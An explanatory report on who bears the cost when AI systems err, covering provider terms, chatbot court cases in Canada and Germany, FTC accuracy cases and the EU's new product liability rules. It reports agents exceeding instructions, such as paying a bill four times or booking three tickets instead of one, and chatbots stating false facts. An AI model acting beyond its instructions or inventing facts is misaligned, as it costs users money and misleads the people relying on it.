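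The recent trend suggests that providers can prevent many of these errors too. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits the decline to better models and tools. Lawyers may also have become more careful after the publicity, and the recent figures may rise as more decisions are found. If Charlotin is right, providers reduced the errors even though customers bore the losses, as Shavell's theory predicts when customers can recognise a risky product. Invented cases are easy to expose and embarrass the company whose model produced them. Providers have less to gain from preventing subtle misreadings of real cases, which are harder to spot.

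### Why providers cover copyright claims but not wrong answers

Anthropic promises to defend business customers, and pay any judgment, if someone claims that their paid use of its models or the output infringes intellectual property. The promise also covers claims about the data Anthropic used for training, and it isn't subject to the liability cap. OpenAI offers similar cover to business customers. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, IBM and Google were also offering such indemnities, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Users of free versions generally don't receive them. The analysis cited by State of AI found that only a third of AI vendors included an intellectual property indemnity as standard.

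The exceptions are broad. Anthropic doesn't cover claims that arise because the customer modified the output or combined it with other technology, as many businesses do before publishing. OpenAI excludes customers who ignored its filtering or citation features, or who should have known that the output was likely to infringe.

The contracts don't state why providers accept the risk that output copies someone else's work but refuse to cover wrong answers. Part of the reason is probably that providers have more control over copying. The provider chose the training data, and a customer can't search it to check whether a paragraph closely resembles someone else's work. Customers can usually check a fact more easily. The exceptions fit this explanation, because they return the risk to customers whose own actions increased it.

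Control can't be the whole explanation, since the provider also has much control over how often its model is wrong. The two risks differ in other ways that matter to an insurer. A copyright claim comes from an outsider who has to prove it, and the provider can manage the defence. The provider may already be fighting the same legal question in its own case. A complaint about a wrong answer comes from the customer, who decided how to use the answer and has a reason to exaggerate the loss.

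Wrong answers are also far more common than copyright claims. In the failed-task example, compensation for missed failures would take 49 of the 61 cents the provider received per task at 80% success, even with a careful customer. Copyright claims against individual customers are probably rare enough that a provider can cover them without noticeably raising its prices, and promising to do so helps it win customers whose lawyers worry about copyright. These differences justify caution about open-ended cover for wrong answers, but they are a weaker reason for refusing to refund even the 50 cents for an attempt that clearly failed.

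### Agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent can cause a loss before the customer can check its work. OpenAI sells personal agents, called dots, that can share information and make purchases for their users. Its service terms make users responsible for supervising their dots, for the actions dots take on their behalf and for any transactions. If a dot makes a mistake with a payment, the user has to raise it with the bank or payment company. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for "all Actions" and warn that these may not work as the user intended.

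The bank may refuse responsibility as well. Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use*, customers are responsible for an agent's errors even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a $300 bill through the bank's website and it pays four times. Under the standard terms, neither the agent's provider nor the bank covers the extra $900. The user may be able to get the money back from the company that received it, and payment laws may help.

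Under OpenAI's wording, a user could argue that a purchase they never asked for was not made on their behalf. Other companies' terms rule out that argument. According to PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*, the software company Docker disclaims liability for anything an agent does "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". Docker also requires customers to cover third-party claims against it over an agent's actions. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such clauses, so it has an interest in alarming buyers, but it also describes a milder example. Splunk, which makes data analysis software, appears to accept liability for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence, while customers are liable for misuse and poor supervision.

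Customers have some control over agents because they decide which accounts an agent can reach and how much it can spend. Neither the provider nor the bank can know what a user intended if the instructions were vague. Clifford Chance advises customers to require human approval for anything with serious legal or financial consequences. But approving every step removes much of the benefit of using an agent. If each check cost $2, checking every action of an agent that takes 100 actions an hour would cost $200 an hour.

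When an agent ignores clear instructions, the provider is much better placed than the customer to prevent the error. Clifford Chance warns that the customer may still bear the whole loss, even after configuring the agent correctly. To dispute liability, the customer would want to show what the agent was told and why it acted as it did, but many standard contracts give customers no right to see the logs they would need.

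## When do courts and regulators hold the seller responsible anyway?

Standard terms make customers bear most of the cost of a wrong answer, but courts and regulators can override them. Tribunals in Canada and Germany have held businesses responsible for what their website chatbots told people. Regulators can act against a company for false advertising, even if it promises nothing in its contract. In the EU, unfair standard terms do not bind consumers. These rules are better at punishing false statements than at making companies disclose what they know. The business that uses a model often pays, rather than the provider that runs it.

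### Businesses that deploy chatbots

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. But the reply linked to a page stating that Air Canada did not give the discount after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

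*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, applied the test for negligent misrepresentation. A customer has to prove that the seller owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

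Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The decision is a weak precedent because other courts don't have to follow a small claims tribunal. The chatbot conversation also took place before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. The airline mentioned terms it thought protected it but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked.

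A German court has since reached a similar result. In April 2025, the AI chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors, told a user that both doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had that qualification, and the rest of the company's website had never claimed they did. A consumer association sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company in May 2026. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes this decision and *Moffatt* as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

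Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it using only accurate material, and that consumers know AI makes mistakes. The court found that the company had enough control over the chatbot, since it had easily fixed the fault after the complaint by adding a new instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. German law also made the company responsible for its contractor. The court thought that many consumers trusted a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company would probably not have installed the chatbot if it had expected customers to distrust it.

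The legal test was easier to meet than in *Moffatt* because the association did not have to prove that anyone had relied on the answers or lost money. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the answers as unfair commercial acts, so it was enough that they were misleading and could lead a consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. No patient received compensation, but the company had to stop making the claims and pay €260 towards the association's costs. It faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation.

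CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the ruling was not final in June because the Hamm court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The Hamm court also left open whether a company is responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with leading questions.

### When the provider speaks to the public itself

Google runs the model behind its AI Overviews and publishes the results above its search listings, so it cannot blame a separate business for deploying the model. In January 2026, the overviews wrongly linked two related publishing companies to scams and subscription traps after confusing them with other firms. In May, Munich's regional court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims or face fines (LG München I, 2026).

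German courts had previously treated search engines leniently because the engines only point to other people's pages. The Munich court considered an AI Overview to be Google's own statement, since the AI had weighed several sources and made connections that none of them contained. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court also considered that the victims would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because no linked website had made the false claim. The publishers had also warned Google in February, by email and through its online form, but Google had not checked the overview against its sources.

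In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The theory matters for other AI products because Google had argued that users can check the answer for themselves, and many providers include a similar argument in their terms. The court replied that being able to check a false statement does not usually excuse it. It also observed that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to open every link.

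Google told The Decoder that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate and that they are designed to reflect information on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google was set to appeal the ruling.

An American court gave more weight to warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025 the Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the claim. Walters had not agreed to those warnings, but they affected how a reasonable reader would understand the answer.

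The Munich and Georgia cases both concerned damage to someone's reputation, so neither is a close guide to what a paying customer could recover after relying on a wrong answer. The publishers could sue without having accepted Google's terms of use, but a ChatGPT subscriber who loses money on bad advice has agreed to check the output and would first have to argue that this clause doesn't defeat the claim.

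### Can the business recover from the model provider?

A business that has to compensate its customers may want its model provider to cover the cost. Suppose an airline pays $2,000 a month for the model behind its chatbot, and the chatbot wrongly promises 1,000 passengers a $500 refund each. If they all claim successfully, the airline owes $500,000. A standard liability cap of 12 months' fees would let the airline recover at most $24,000 from the provider, and it would probably get nothing because the provider never promised accurate output.

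Neither *Moffatt* nor the Hamm ruling decided a claim by a business against its AI supplier. Aesthetify might have one against the firm that built its chatbot, depending on their contract. A claim against the developer of the underlying model would be harder, because the Hamm court found that Aesthetify should have anticipated questions about its doctors' qualifications and could easily have prevented the false answers. The business can often prevent such errors at the lowest cost, but not when the model ignores a clear instruction, and the standard terms don't distinguish between the two cases.

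Liability can still affect the provider indirectly. An airline that pays for its chatbot's errors has a reason to measure them over thousands of conversations and switch to a more accurate model. Passengers can't measure the error rate because each sees only a few answers. But the airline has less incentive to do so if few customers claim. If a chatbot's mistakes cost 5,000 people $500 each and one in a hundred recovers the money, the airline pays $25,000 for errors that cost its customers $2.5 million.

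California has banned the defence that Air Canada and Aesthetify tried. Since January 2026, under AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to both model providers and the businesses that use their models, but the person suing still has to prove the rest of the case. A company can also still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. A provider could therefore blame an airline's instructions to the chatbot, and the airline could blame the model. AB 316 also does not change the liability cap in the contract between them.

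### Advertised accuracy and measured accuracy

Advertising law is harder for a seller to avoid by contract, because it applies to what the seller says before anyone signs. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading claims and omissions, and it requires companies to have evidence for factual claims before publishing them. This requirement is particularly useful for AI, since most buyers can't measure a product's error rate themselves.

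Workado sold a program meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed the program was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, about as accurate as a coin toss.

The FTC attributed the gap to Workado having trained or fine-tuned its model only to classify academic writing. A detector can do well on student essays and badly on blog posts, so even an accurate test result can mislead buyers if the seller advertises it for a wider range of writing. That principle could matter to model developers that publish scores from a favourable setup, though a developer that clearly describes the setup would face much less legal risk than Workado did.

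The order, which the FTC later made final, bars Workado from making claims about how well its product works without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the agency. CyberScoop notes that the company did not formally admit wrongdoing.

In 2024, Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies over a more ambitious claim. The company sold hospitals software that used AI to summarise patients' records and draft clinical notes. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a buyer would have needed to know how Pieces distinguished critical errors from severe ones.

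A hospital had little chance of checking either figure. To be 95% confident that a rate was below one in 100,000, it would have to examine about 300,000 outputs and find no such error. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, said the figures were probably inaccurate, but *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) gives no measured rate for comparison. The case against Pieces is therefore less clear than the one against Workado. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately.

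The settlement involved no payment, but it required Pieces to disclose its metrics clearly and to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harms and misuses. These duties go further than a ban on false claims, because they require the company to volunteer unfavorable information. Only Pieces agreed to them, so they don't apply to its competitors.

Later cases have covered a wider range of claims. The table compares what each company advertised with what the authority alleged.

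| Company | Claim | Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | 98% accuracy at detecting AI text | 53% on general-purpose content | Needs evidence for future claims |
| Pieces Technologies | Severe errors below 1 in 100,000 | Probably inaccurate | Must disclose metrics and known harms |
| IntelliVision | Facial recognition free of gender or racial bias | False, misleading or unsupported | Final order |
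| Air AI | Substantial earnings and a refund guarantee | False | Ban on marketing business opportunities; $50,000 payment |
| Cox Media Group and two others | An AI marketing service called "Active Listening" | Falsely described | $930,000 in total |

A small seller can end up paying little for a false claim. The FTC accused Air AI, whose customers included many small businesses, of misrepresenting how well its product performed, among other things. CFO Dive reports that the settlement included an $18 million judgment, which the agency largely suspended because the company and its owners could not pay. They had to pay $50,000, less than 0.3% of the judgment. In the Cox Media Group case, the FTC (2026) obtained much more from three firms that could presumably afford it.

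The terms the FTC announced for Workado's order included no payment, though each later violation can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. A company that expects the agency to overlook small sellers may therefore profit from its first false claim. A large provider has more money to lose, and its published claims attract more attention.

### Italy's demand for clearer warnings

In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened proceedings against the companies behind DeepSeek. It alleged, under the EU rule against misleading omissions, that they had not warned users clearly and immediately enough that the model could invent information. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings, so it did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

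The proceedings show that a regulator can require a provider to disclose a weakness. But users who read a general warning learn only that the model makes mistakes, which many of them already know. Someone deciding how carefully to check its answers would find it much more useful to know whether it invents one in ten or one in a thousand, and which subjects it gets wrong most often.

A warning can also protect the provider more than the customer. In *Walters*, OpenAI won partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. A prominent warning costs the provider very little, and it satisfies the regulator and strengthens the provider's defence without making the model more accurate.

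### The states' claims against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. The states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They also allege that OpenAI falsely described ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable". Their examples include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

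Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, the first state to do so, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Texas followed in October with a suit under its consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California's attorney general sued in November, also accusing the company of deceptive claims about safety (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The states still have to prove these allegations.

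The claim about reliability may be harder to prove than the one against Workado. A test can show that a 98% accuracy figure is false, but "trustworthy and reliable" has no obvious threshold. American courts often dismiss vague praise as puffery, sales talk that reasonable customers don't take literally. OpenAI could also point to its terms, which tell users to check the output before relying on it.

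The states could reply that few people read the terms, and that a warning there doesn't correct a misleading impression from the advertising. The judge in the case over Anthropic's Max plans was unimpressed by an explanation two links away from the sales page. The states' case would be stronger still if they obtained internal tests showing that OpenAI knew its public statements were wrong. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over such documents, which ordinary customers can't obtain.

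### Why it can be safer to say less

Workado can comply with the FTC's order by no longer advertising its accuracy. CyberScoop quotes the letter the FTC drafted for Workado to send its customers: "We've stopped making those claims." The order does not require Workado to publish the real figure in place of the false one, so customers may not learn it.

If two providers sell models that each get 10% of tax questions wrong, the one that advertises 99% accuracy risks an investigation. The other is much harder to accuse of deception if it describes its model as "built for tax professionals" and publishes no test results. A third provider that honestly advertised 90% accuracy might lose customers to the second, because the published figure draws attention to mistakes that the second provider's customers can't see. Buyers could treat missing test results as a bad sign, but only if they know that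 the seller has tested its model.

US enforcement policy widens this gap. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" at the FTC, which has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about their capabilities. Under this approach, a company that describes a poor product modestly has less to fear than one that exaggerates what a better product can do.

Rules against false statements still cover some of the most direct ways to cheat, such as overstating the number of tokens on an invoice or naming one model in a reply when another produced it. If an investigator could prove either, the provider would be in a weak position whatever its terms said about accuracy. The law is much weaker against a provider that never discloses its error rate, how much reasoning a typical task needs or which base model its product uses.

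The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's output contrary to their reasonable expectations. In principle, this could apply to a provider that secretly made its model less accurate, even if it had never advertised any level of accuracy. But a provider could avoid the problem by describing the model's aims truthfully, and the proposal seems mainly concerned with ideological or legal pressure on output, not with cost-cutting.

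### Terms that do not bind European consumers

The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive applies even when a seller has made no false statement. A term that creates a significant imbalance between the parties is unfair only if the consumer did not negotiate it individually, and consumers negotiate almost no chatbot subscriptions. The Directive lists terms that may be unfair, but a court has to consider the circumstances of each contract.

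Several standard clauses in AI contracts resemble items on that list. A low liability cap or a broad disclaimer could count as an inappropriate limit on a consumer's rights. The list also includes terms that let the seller change the service without a valid reason stated in the contract, and terms that make it harder for consumers to go to court, such as some arbitration clauses. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that a clause applying only foreign law is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking they have lost the protection of their own country's mandatory rules.

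An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract usually remains in force. The Court of Justice decided in 2012 that national courts may not rewrite an unfair term to make it reasonable. Suppose a consumer loses €3,000 and the terms limit the provider's liability to €240. A court that finds the cap unfair has to ignore it and apply the ordinary rules on compensation. It can't raise the cap to €1,000 instead. This gives companies a reason to write moderate clauses, since an extreme one may leave them with no protection.

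Even without the cap, the customer still needs a right to compensation. The EU's rules on digital services help establish one by requiring a service to match its description, be fit for its usual purposes and perform as consumers can reasonably expect. A provider can depart from what consumers would normally expect only if it tells the customer about the specific shortcoming and the customer separately and expressly accepts it. A general statement that the service comes "as is" is unlikely to be enough.

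If the service falls short, the customer can ask the provider to fix it, and may be entitled to a price reduction or to end the contract. A single wrong answer would often not count as falling short, since a reasonable consumer expects a chatbot to make some mistakes. A coding service that performed much worse than usual for six weeks would be more likely to count. The customer might then recover part of the subscription price but would find it harder to recover the cost of a failed project. Compensation for losses of that kind depends on national law.

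The Directive does not let courts assess whether the price is fair for what the customer gets, as long as the contract explains both in plain language. A subscriber therefore can't use the Directive to argue that €200 a month is too much for an AI service. If the contract describes the allowance only as a multiple of another plan's unknown limit, the subscriber might argue that this isn't plain language, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

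Most customers have too little money at stake to justify a lawsuit. Legal action by consumer associations is probably the more realistic threat to a large AI provider. They can ask courts to prohibit unfair terms for everyone, much as one did over Aesthetify's statements. The Directive does not protect businesses, even one-person companies with no more bargaining power than a consumer. Some national laws, including Germany's, let courts review standard terms between businesses, but companies generally have to rely on negotiation.

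### Could federal law override the state rules?

The American rules are less secure because Congress could replace some of them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, but proposals to override state rules have continued.

The 2025 ban would have exempted general laws that treat AI the same way as comparable technology. A state could still have sued a provider for false advertising, because the same rule applies to car dealers and airlines. AB 316 would have been at greater risk because it applies only to AI and deals with liability.

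The FTC's proposed policy statement would also put pressure on states. It warns that steering a model's output may deceive consumers even when a company does so to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's AI Act. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets existing law and can't by itself repeal a state statute. But a provider facing conflicting demands from the FTC and a state might challenge the state law in court.

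Losing AB 316 would probably matter less than losing the states' general consumer laws. The tribunal in *Moffatt* and the Hamm court both rejected the argument that a chatbot is responsible for itself, and neither relied on an AI statute. American judges could do the same under ordinary negligence law. State consumer laws would be harder to replace, because they let attorneys general investigate a provider's claims and sue on behalf of thousands of people whose individual losses are too small to take to court.

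## Will the new EU product liability rules make secrecy costly?

The EU's new product liability rules, which take effect on 9 December 2026, give AI providers a stronger reason to disclose information than consumer law does. A person who claims that an AI product injured them can ask a court to order the provider to disclose evidence. If the provider doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. But the rules cover only injury, damaged property and lost private data, not purely financial losses.

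### Software becomes a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by a defective product even if they took every reasonable precaution, which lawyers call liability without fault. The new directive counts software as a product. Its recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles, extend the definition to AI systems and to software that people use over the internet (*Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024), so a provider can't escape liability by keeping the model on its own servers.

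A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The test is safety, not quality, so a chatbot that writes dull advertisements isn't defective. According to the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. That is stricter than the Georgia court's approach in *Walters*, where warnings about errors helped OpenAI win.

The company that developed the product is liable, as is any company that sells it under its own name. If a faulty component made the product defective, the component's manufacturer is usually liable too, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Someone hurt by a health app could sue the app's seller and, if the underlying model was at fault, the model's developer. A seller that hides whose model it uses makes it harder to sue the developer, but remains liable itself.

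The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a paid product on an AI model released this way, that company could be the only one an injured person can sue.

The rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed from 9 December. Models already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules unless the provider substantially modifies them. This gap should close quickly because developers replace their models often. Anthropic, for example, went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months.

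A bigger gap is that each of the 27 member states has to write the directive into its own law. By August 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, as *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company and has to rely on existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive where they can.

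### How a court can obtain the provider's records

A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. With an AI service, most of the evidence about the defect is on the provider's servers. The directive deals with this in two stages, disclosure and presumption.

To obtain disclosure, the claimant must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the provider to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the provider to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters for AI because a judge could do little with millions of lines of raw logs. The provider can in turn ask for evidence from the claimant, such as the rest of a conversation.

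If the provider fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The recitals describe this presumption as an incentive to comply. Courts also presume a defect if the product doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

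A claimant may still struggle to prove a defect after the provider has disclosed everything, because nobody can easily explain why a model with billions of parameters gave a particular answer. If proving a defect or causation is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or prove that the difficulty exists. Suppose a national court normally has to be about 90% sure of a defect. Evidence that made a defect 60% likely would usually fail, but would probably be enough under this rule.

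The provider can rebut each of these presumptions, for example by showing that the model gave the correct answer and the seller's app displayed it wrongly.

A provider can't withhold evidence merely because it contains trade secrets. The court must weigh the provider's interest in confidentiality when deciding what it has to disclose. The court can then limit who reads the documents or attends the hearing, or accept redacted copies. These protections largely address one of the better reasons for hiding a model's reasoning, which is that competitors could copy it.

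They also mean that other customers may learn very little. A provider might have to show a claimant that its model gets one dosage question in 500 wrong, while everyone else still sees only its published test scores. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, but a provider can avoid a judgment by settling early, so it may lose money because of its secrecy and still keep the information from other customers.

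The disclosure rules will also be stronger in some countries than in others. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) compares the national drafts. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from information it already holds. Finland's doesn't, and it rules out fines and bailiffs as ways to enforce an order. A claimant in Denmark could ask for a table of every similar error the provider had recorded, while one in Finland might get only existing reports. Finland's approach seems to conflict with the recitals, which state that evidence includes documents the defendant must create by compiling available information. However, Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain there.

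### Contract terms and updates

A provider can't use its contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive, so the standard liability caps don't apply. A ChatGPT subscriber with €20,000 in covered losses could claim the full amount, even if the terms limited OpenAI's liability to 12 months' fees. The court wouldn't have to decide whether the cap is fair, as it would in a claim under unfair-terms law.

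The provider can still argue that the user was careless. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so telling users in the terms to check every answer could still help the provider somewhat. This is close to Shavell's solution. Companies can also still divide the cost among themselves by contract. An app seller that has compensated a user might recover only a small part of the money from the model's provider if their contract caps liability.

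Manufacturers of physical goods can often avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the product left the factory. A provider that can still update its software usually can't, because the directive treats the product as still under the provider's control. Suppose a health assistant was safe at launch, but a later update made it lose information about a patient's allergies mid-conversation, much as a bug made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning. The provider would be liable for a resulting injury even if the update was an honest mistake.

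The directive doesn't oblige companies to provide updates. But if a product becomes unsafe because it lacks a security update that the manufacturer could have supplied, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the product went on sale. Releasing a better model doesn't by itself make an older one defective.

A provider also gains little by not testing its model. It can avoid liability if the defect could not have been discovered even with the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, regardless of what the company itself knew. It would be hard to argue in 2026 that nobody could have known a language model might invent a medical fact. Most of the national drafts Freeman and colleagues compare keep this defence, but Finland's leaves it out.

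### An injury and a wasted €2,700

Suppose a health app recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine. The user follows the advice, spends a week in hospital, loses €3,000 in wages and pays €1,500 in medical costs. The directive covers personal injury and the resulting financial losses, so the user could claim €4,500. National law would determine whether they could also claim for pain and suffering.

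The user would first have to deal with an awkward distinction in the recitals, under which software is a product but information is not, and the rules shouldn't apply to the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that wrong health advice in a column did not make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed the column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, which should have said minutes.

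The seller could argue that the app's answer was information, like the column. The user could reply that the defect was in the software that produced the answer, and that the recitals explicitly include AI systems and recognise that software can cause damage when it runs. This is a reasonable argument, since a newspaper doesn't generate a new answer for each reader, but the directive's text doesn't settle the question. The case would be much easier if the software had set the dose on an insulin pump, because that is clearly more than publishing information.

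If the court accepted that the directive applied, a saved copy of the conversation and the hospital records would probably make the claim plausible. The user could then request the provider's logs, its tests on dosage questions, reports of similar errors, and the model version and settings in use that day. The case would be stronger if the seller had advertised the app for medical questions, because courts consider how a company presents its product and how people can be expected to use it.

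Suppose a customer tells an agent to book one flight for less than €400, and it books three non-refundable tickets at €900 each. The customer has lost €2,700, but nobody is hurt, no property is damaged and no data is lost. The directive excludes this kind of pure economic loss, however clear the agent's mistake. Its disclosure rules don't help either, because they apply only to claims for damage it covers. The customer has to rely on contract law, consumer law or the airline's goodwill. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, which it describes as liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

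Small changes to the facts can change the answer.

| What went wrong | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| A wrong dose puts a user in hospital | Possibly, if the answer doesn't count as mere information |
| An agent deletes a family's only copy of its photos | Yes, if the software was defective |
| An agent deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the files were for work |
| Faulty software ruins a laptop used for both work and leisure | Yes, if the software was defective |
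| An agent buys three tickets instead of one | No, because the loss is only money |
| A provider bills for tokens it never generated | No, for the same reason |
| A court fines a lawyer for citing an invented case | No, for the same reason |

Companies can't claim compensation under the directive, because it protects only natural persons. A self-employed person can claim for an injury, but not for work data or for property used exclusively for work. The directive therefore doesn't cover most of the losses described in earlier sections, including overbilling, failed business tasks and the cost of checking output. Secretly substituting a cheaper model matters under the directive only if the substitute causes harm that the directive covers. In that case, the provider might have to disclose in court which model it had used.

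The exclusion follows from the directive's aim of protecting people's health and property, and it leaves other losses to national law. Customers and providers can also agree in advance who will bear a financial loss, whereas a bystander hit by a delivery robot has no contract with its manufacturer. But most AI customers have to accept the provider's standard terms.

### Would providers keep better records?

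Liability can discourage a company from keeping records. A log that shows a model recommending a dangerous dose is evidence for the injured person, so a provider that expects to lose such cases might prefer not to keep one. Whether the new rules reverse this incentive depends on how courts treat missing records.

A hypothetical provider faces 100 claims a year of €50,000 each. If it keeps full records, they prove a defect in 60 cases and clear the provider in the other 40, so it pays €3 million. The table shows what it might pay if it keeps no records. The percentages are invented, but their order follows from the rules.

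| How the court treats missing records | Claims that succeed | Provider pays |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant must prove the defect without them | 10% | €0.5 million |
| The court presumes a defect if proof is too difficult and a defect is likely | 40% | €2 million |
| The court presumes a defect because the records are missing | 90% | €4.5 million |

With no presumption, the provider saves €2.5 million by keeping no records. If missing records always led to a presumption, it would save €1.5 million by keeping them. In the middle case, it would still save €1 million by keeping none. But a safer provider, whose records would prove a defect in only 20 of the 100 claims, would pay €1 million with records and €2 million without them. It would want to keep them, and missing records would then be a sign of a riskier product.

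The directive's wording leaves some doubt about which rule applies when a provider never created logs. A court can order a provider to disclose only evidence at its disposal, which arguably excludes logs it never created. The presumption for failing to disclose might then not apply, and the claimant would have to rely on the weaker rule on excessive difficulty. A provider that destroyed its logs after receiving a complaint would be in a worse position, though the directive leaves penalties for disobeying a disclosure order to national law.

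The doubt is smaller where another law requires records. According to the recitals, a court should presume that a product is defective if it can't log its operation as EU or national law requires. This could reinforce rules such as the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems. But a general chatbot that recommends a recipe or a stretching exercise probably isn't high-risk, and its provider may have no specific duty to log the conversation.

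Providers also have good reasons to delete records. Conversations about health or money are sensitive, and data protection law, which the directive leaves unchanged, restricts how long companies may keep personal data. But an injured person normally has three years to claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, up to ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. A provider that deletes conversations after 30 days could be protecting both its users' privacy and its own legal position. It could reduce the conflict between privacy and evidence by deleting conversations, which users can save themselves, but keeping test results, model versions and settings for years.

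Law firms are already advising companies to prepare. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* recommends better documentation, revised contracts, more insurance and greater transparency in system design. Reed Smith advises companies to locate their test results and update histories and work out how quickly they could explain them to a court. It also suggests procedures to protect privileged legal analysis, which a court can't order a company to disclose. In many EU countries, that protection doesn't cover advice from a company's own lawyers, so some companies may hire outside lawyers to oversee sensitive safety reviews. This could keep part of the analysis out of court.

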